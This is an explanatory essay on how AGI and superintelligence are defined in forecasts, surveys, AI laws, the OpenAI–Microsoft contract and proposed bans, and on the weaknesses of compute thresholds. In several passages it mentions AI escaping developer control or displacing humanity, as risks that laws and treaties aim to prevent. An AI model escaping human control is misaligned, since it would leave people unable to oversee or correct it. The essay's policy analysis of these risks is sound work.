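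Indicators can help people tell whether AI is developing quickly. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, compared a slow future, in which AI had changed nothing fundamental by 2035, with a fast one, in which AGI might arrive soon after 2028. According to the essay, most of its indicators would show major progress by 2026 in the fast future. These indicators included superhuman scores in mathematics, rising spending on data centres, and AI agents that people used for long tasks.

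Some of these indicators are easy to check. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI declared the hardest level of its FrontierMath test saturated, according to QbitAI. Tom's Hardware reported that four large technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. Another indicator, at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first "reasoning" models, is harder to check because people would argue about it almost as much as about AGI.

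### How much the wording changes the date

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, both based on tests. The easier one is by Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs
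- score at least 90% on questions that require common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets a harder standard. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and try to identify it as a machine. It must also do well on a broad set of exam questions, solve interview-style programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car when connected to suitable robotic hardware.

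In July 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. Much of the four-year gap probably comes from robotics and the tougher Turing test, since language models are already very good at written exams and programming.

In October 2025, the forecast for weakly general AI was October 2027. It then moved ten months later, even though AI was improving very quickly. One plausible reason is the forecast's detailed criteria. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could get every answer right and still not qualify. There is also little money to be made by having a new model explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date may depend as much on when somebody runs the tests as on when an AI could pass them.

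Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes forecasting questions, tried to make the Turing test harder to pass by trickery. His version lasts at least two hours, and the judges and human competitors must all be experts on current AI and how it fails. The judges do their best to identify the AI, while the human competitors do the same to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human competitors. With five human competitors, for example, it would pass if half of the judges guessed that one of the people was the machine.

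Barnett's rules close many of the gaps that let simple chatbots fool careless judges. But an AI far more capable than any person might fail the test because it answers too well, or because its developer trained it never to claim to be human. The question also resolves on the date someone publishes a credible report that an AI has passed, which could be long after an AI could first pass.

Definitions that seem to mean the same thing can produce very different dates. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

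The 69-year gap makes little sense if an occupation is a collection of tasks, because a machine that could do every task could do every job. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anybody adopted them. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon, which perhaps made the difficulties more vivid. Either way, a newspaper could use the same survey to report that experts expect AI to overtake people in the 2040s, or that they expect it in the next century.

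In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a particularly demanding definition, under which an AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it had arrived, which suggests only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panellists could not agree that AGI had arrived if AI had killed them, so forecasts on even this capability-based question might underestimate the chance of AGI in the way described above.

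The 2023 study of disagreement gives the clearest comparison between a definition based on ability and one based on power, because the same people made forecasts under both. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically important areas, and the worried participants gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

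| What has to happen | Who made the forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
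| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Worried participants, 2023 | 2045 |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Sceptics, 2023 | 2450 |

These forecasts come from different people in different years, so wording does not explain every difference. The last two rows show the effect of the definition most clearly, because those people largely agreed about how capable AI would become this century. A sceptic and someone who is worried can accept nearly the same forecast if AGI means high performance in most fields, but the sceptic will put it four centuries later than the worried person if AGI means AI with power over humanity.

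Forecasts also depend on which catastrophe is chosen. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, roughly ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance. This question is better than extinction for testing predictions of disaster, because survivors could score the forecasts.

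### Separate milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, forecasts several stages of AI capability instead of relying on a single date for AGI. One stage is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. Later stages include an AI that is better at AI research than the best human researchers.

Forecasting each stage separately is useful because the stages affect each other. An automated coder would speed up AI research, which would bring the later stages closer. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to outperform top experts at almost everything in 2032. One expects an automated coder in 2027, followed by five years of fairly steady progress. The other expects an automated coder in 2031, followed by a sudden acceleration. They agree on when AGI will arrive, but a government that waited for the automated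 coder before acting would have five years to prepare in the first case and one in the second.

Earlier milestones also let people correct their forecasts sooner. If no automated coder has appeared by 2031, the first forecaster has important evidence without waiting to see whether AGI arrives. Outsiders would still need good information from the companies to know whether AI had replaced the programmers or just written most of the code while people decided what to build.

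### Clear answers that say little about danger

A question can have excellent resolution criteria and still be of little use for judging the risk that worries people. In the 2023 study, the answers to six of the nearer-term questions would not have changed either group's median estimate of catastrophe. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030. Another was whether AI systems would independently write articles for good academic journals and several of the most popular phone apps. Many people would treat either development as a sign of AGI, but the participants didn't think the answers would help them much in judging whether AI would destroy humanity.

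The same is true of Metaculus's harder question. An AI that could break into most of the world's computers would not count as general if it could not assemble the model car, so the answer could remain "not yet" after AI had become extremely dangerous. The answer could also be "yes" for a system that threatened nobody. A user of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raised the related worry that a rigid model might meet the criteria without being able to develop new abilities. Traders put the chance that the question was too weak at 76%, but there were only a few of them, and the market's creator would decide the answer by whether they felt comfortable calling the system AGI.

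Forecasters can reduce these problems by asking separately when an AI will pass a stated test and how likely a catastrophe is if one does. They can score answers to the first question. They care more about the second, but a good record on the first is only weak evidence that someone is right about the second. A forecast of the test date might also be confirmed only after it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

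## What each definition does in laws, treaties and contracts

A badly worded law can do more harm than a badly worded forecasting question, because it may stop a harmless AI or leave a dangerous one unregulated. A law about dangerous AI has to identify the harm it exists to prevent. It also needs a trigger, a condition that brings a duty into force and that somebody can check before the harm happens.

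Drink-driving laws combine a harm to prevent with a test that can be done beforehand. Legislators passed them to prevent deaths, but a police officer enforces them by measuring the alcohol in a driver's breath and doesn't have to work out whether that driver would have killed someone. Some people drive safely above the limit and others dangerously below it, but the reading lets the officer act before a crash, and researchers can check the limit against thousands of past crashes.

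A law can use a catastrophe-based definition of AGI to describe the harm and a checkable definition to determine when its rules apply. Legislators then need a checkable condition that closely tracks the risk of that harm, and they have no past AI catastrophes to test it against.

### Three laws that don't depend on AGI

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but none of these laws depends on whether a model is AGI.

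| Law | Harm | Trigger for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk" to health, safety, security, rights or society | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | More than 10²⁶ training operations and revenue above $500 million a year |
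| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California's | The same as California's |

The operations are the additions, multiplications and other calculations that a developer's computers perform while training a model.

California's law counts a disaster only if the AI contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight in either case, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

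Computing power and revenue determine which companies have these duties, and the description of the catastrophe defines the risks they have to assess. The duties apply without anyone having to show that a model could kill 50 people.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, in June 2025, that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This came close to making the catastrophe the trigger, since a company would have had to judge that risk to know whether it could release the model. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and follows California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It will be easier for companies to comply with, but the state will have less power to stop a dangerous release.

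The EU describes the harm much more loosely. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, systemic risk includes a large effect on the European market, as well as reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" if that damage can spread widely. The definition sets no number of deaths, so it covers both extinction and much smaller harms.

The EU's trigger is unusual because it compares models with each other. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and one of them then builds a far better one. Under a literal reading, the other four companies' models would no longer qualify, although they would be as dangerous as before.

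The computing threshold avoids this problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including how autonomous it is, how well it learns new tasks, what tools it can use and how many people use it, according to the copy of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Officials presume that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. A model could therefore qualify partly because it is popular, which is a poor guide to whether it could help someone make a weapon.

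Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can challenge the presumption, but must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. This is a sensible way to use a proxy, because the number of operations gives officials a quick first answer and a developer with better evidence can correct it. But the developer has to show that an ability is absent, which is hard for a model near the frontier.

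Another advantage of a computing threshold is that developers can usually predict before training whether a model will cross it, because they have to reserve huge numbers of chips in advance. Tests of the finished model come later, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanation of its rules, says that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

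The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This could matter a great deal for the worst risks, because an AI might escape or help build its successor at that stage. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models the Act does cover. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

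### Why computing thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose that a certain ability takes 10²⁶ operations this year, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After t years, a developer would need

C(t) = 10²⁶ × 2⁻ᵗ

operations. The requirement would fall below California's threshold as soon as the methods improved at all, and below the EU's after about 3.3 years. A new model could then have the same dangerous ability as the old one without crossing either line.

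As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, including companies far behind the leaders, so the threshold can cover many harmless models. It can also miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently enough to stay below it, and it misses improvements made after training, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Regulators have struggled before to keep a technical threshold up to date. In the 1990s, American export controls restricted the sale of "high-performance computers", first defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. The Institute for Law & AI notes that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers became faster. The controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries.

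The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. In February, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July.

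Frequent updates also make it harder for a company planning a training run to know which rules will apply when it finishes. California's law requires a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Letting officials change a threshold quickly helps it keep up with the technology, but also gives them more power over which companies have to comply.

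Revenue thresholds spare small companies from paperwork they can't afford, but they can also exempt a company that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a very powerful model without selling anything. Under California's law, that company would have some duties as a frontier developer, but its revenue would be too low for the heaviest ones.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For several years, billions of dollars depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received the right to sell technology based only on OpenAI's "pre-AGI" work. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the new technology would end. The idea was that something so powerful should benefit everybody rather than belong to one investor.

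The definition of AGI was extremely important in OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to an item reproduced in Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract used the paid-work standard from OpenAI's charter. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reports that the board's six members would decide when that standard was met. Neither they nor Microsoft had an agreed list of work to test.

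*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the later changes. The $100 billion profit standard reportedly came from a 2023 agreement. The sum was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Profit is a strange measure of intelligence, but an investor could reasonably want this term because it prevented OpenAI from using AGI to cut off its backers until it had technology that could earn enough to pay them in full.

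In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. A verified declaration would also change much less than under the original deal. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would end in 2030 in any case. But Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI.

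Having a panel decide was better than letting one party decide, but it did not make the definition checkable. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or which definition it would use. Another part of the deal relied on computing power, which is easier to measure. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, limits on computing power would apply to Microsoft's models.

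In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later they removed the main contractual consequences of reaching AGI. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays a share of its revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Quartz (2026) concluded that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI before working out what each company owed.

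The companies had replaced AGI with dates and a sum of money. Nobody needs a panel to establish that it is 2030.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, reporters asked its president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, 2026).

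Such a remark would have been much riskier under the October 2025 terms, because Microsoft might have asked whether it was a declaration of AGI, and the panel might have had to meet. By September, OpenAI could use the term "AGI" to promote a product without owing or gaining anything under the contract.

### Who gains when developers judge their own status

A company's incentive to say it has AGI depends on the consequences of saying so. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, a verified declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year at Microsoft's expense. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to say it had AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

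A safety law would reverse this incentive. If classifying a model as AGI brought inspections and delays, OpenAI would have a reason to say that its models still made too many mistakes to qualify. If the definition were vague enough, the company could tell investors that a model was AGI and tell regulators that it wasn't, without lying to either.

Developers can also change their target. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki said in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They preferred to "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Setting a more specific goal is reasonable for a research team, but it would work badly in a law, because the company could decide what counted as success after seeing what it had built.

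Counting training operations leaves less room for this kind of judgement. Developers usually do the counting themselves, just as they run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, but an outside auditor with access to a company's records could check the count fairly easily. Even an independent auditor would find it far harder to check whether a model could take over.

### Proposals to stop the most dangerous systems

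Some people want to ban AI that could overpower humanity rather than regulate it. The definition matters more in a ban than in a duty to report, because a company whose work fell under the definition would have to stop that work.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a capability, but the statement included no test or threshold for it. A petition can leave these out because its purpose is to show what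 people want, but an inspector could not enforce a ban without them.

MIRI has gone much further towards rules an inspector could apply. Its draft treaty defines superintelligence partly by the ability to destroy humanity, but its 2025 proposal for an international agreement does not rely on anyone detecting that ability. The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also require owners to register computing clusters larger than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent.

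The prohibition would begin at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. It would have banned GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, though few people, if any, think GPT-4 could have destroyed humanity. MIRI accepts this because it doesn't know how much computing power a superintelligence would need, and the amount may fall as methods improve. For the same reason, MIRI would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

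Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, also relies on computing power. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system that matched or exceeded top human ability in all three would be full AGI. He calls systems with only one or two of these properties "Tool AI", and says they could still be extremely useful.

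Aguirre would put hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. The limit on running AI is meant to stop systems from thinking and acting too fast for people to control, and it also covers some of the improvement that a limit on training misses. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from strict liability.

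His definition has a practical advantage, because companies can see how to comply with it. A developer could build a system that excelled at many tasks but could not act without a person's approval. Courts would still have to decide how much autonomy was "high", and developers would have a reason to describe an agent as a tool. The computing limits don't depend on how autonomous a system is.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could operate for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed people in most fields, and potentially modify itself in ways that might get round human control. Developers would have to put any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train through a government testing programme before deploying it, even if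 no one had shown that it met this definition.

When the people most worried about extinction write detailed rules, they often choose measurable triggers. They cite the risk of catastrophe as the reason for a rule and use computing power to decide when it applies. They disagree with companies and less worried legislators mainly about how low the threshold should be and what should happen above it.

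### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, and others object that legislators cannot define superintelligence well enough to ban it. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and people disagree about what it could do. "Smarter than all humans" might cover an AI that designs better medicines than any scientist but threatens nobody. If officials had to decide case by case which systems a ban covered, they would have enormous power over a valuable industry. US courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

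The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued against Ball in a public debate. He compared AI with medicines, whose makers must show that a drug is safe before selling it. Regulators could require this without defining every dangerous drug. Similarly, a government could make developers show that a powerful model would not escape human control, without settling whether to call it superintelligent.

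This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A drug regulator still needs to know which products are drugs, and an AI regulator would need to know which models had to go through the process. It could use a computing threshold to decide that. It would then have to decide what evidence of safety was enough, since nobody can safely run the equivalent of a drug trial for an AI takeover.

Ball's objection is therefore strong against a law that bans superintelligence without defining it. It is much weaker against MIRI's limits, because a court could understand a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The better objection to those limits is that they would stop a lot of harmless and useful work.

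An agreement can also use a term like "superintelligence" without needing to define it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the accord was voluntary. The accord's commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company can meet these commitments without deciding whether any of its models is superintelligent. A commitment to stop before building superintelligence would need a definition, because the auditor would have to know where the company was supposed to stop.

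### Who pays for each mistake

Any trigger will sometimes stop a harmless system or miss a dangerous one. How cautious it should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs D, and would otherwise bring benefits worth B. If stopping it would prevent the disaster and lose all the benefits, stopping it is better on average when

pD > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + D).

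If a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the government should stop the model when the chance of disaster is above about 1%. If the disaster would cost only $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%. For extinction, almost any cost people choose makes the acceptable probability tiny.

That doesn't justify banning every model with a large training run. For most models, p may be even smaller, and a rule that stops hundreds of them loses the benefits of each one. Those benefits could include saved lives, if an AI would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner. A country that stops its own developers while others continue may also lose influence over how people build the most powerful systems, without making the world safer.

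The two mistakes harm different people. When a government stops a harmless model, the developer and its investors lose money immediately and know who is responsible. Customers and patients lose too, though a patient may never learn that a treatment could have come earlier. When a government misses a dangerous model, most of the victims may be people who never used it and had no say in its release. Developers therefore have much stronger reasons to complain about false alarms than about missed dangers, and they can afford better lobbyists than future victims can.

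How crude a threshold can be also depends on how severe a duty it triggers. California can tolerate a crude one because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to do some paperwork and perhaps make a few unwelcome disclosures. A ban at the same threshold could put that developer out of business. Legislators can reduce the damage to developers of harmless models by using a low, simple trigger for reporting and testing, and requiring more evidence before they order a company to stop. This works only if the tests can tell dangerous models from harmless ones and the company has to wait for the results.

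The strict liability Aguirre proposes would make developers bear more of the cost of missed dangers. A company that expected to pay for a $5 billion cyberattack would have a good reason to prevent it. But a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion in damage, and once the damage exceeds what the company can pay, a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra. After human extinction, no court would exist to order payment, so liability would add no deterrent beyond the prospect of the developer losing its business and its owners losing their lives.
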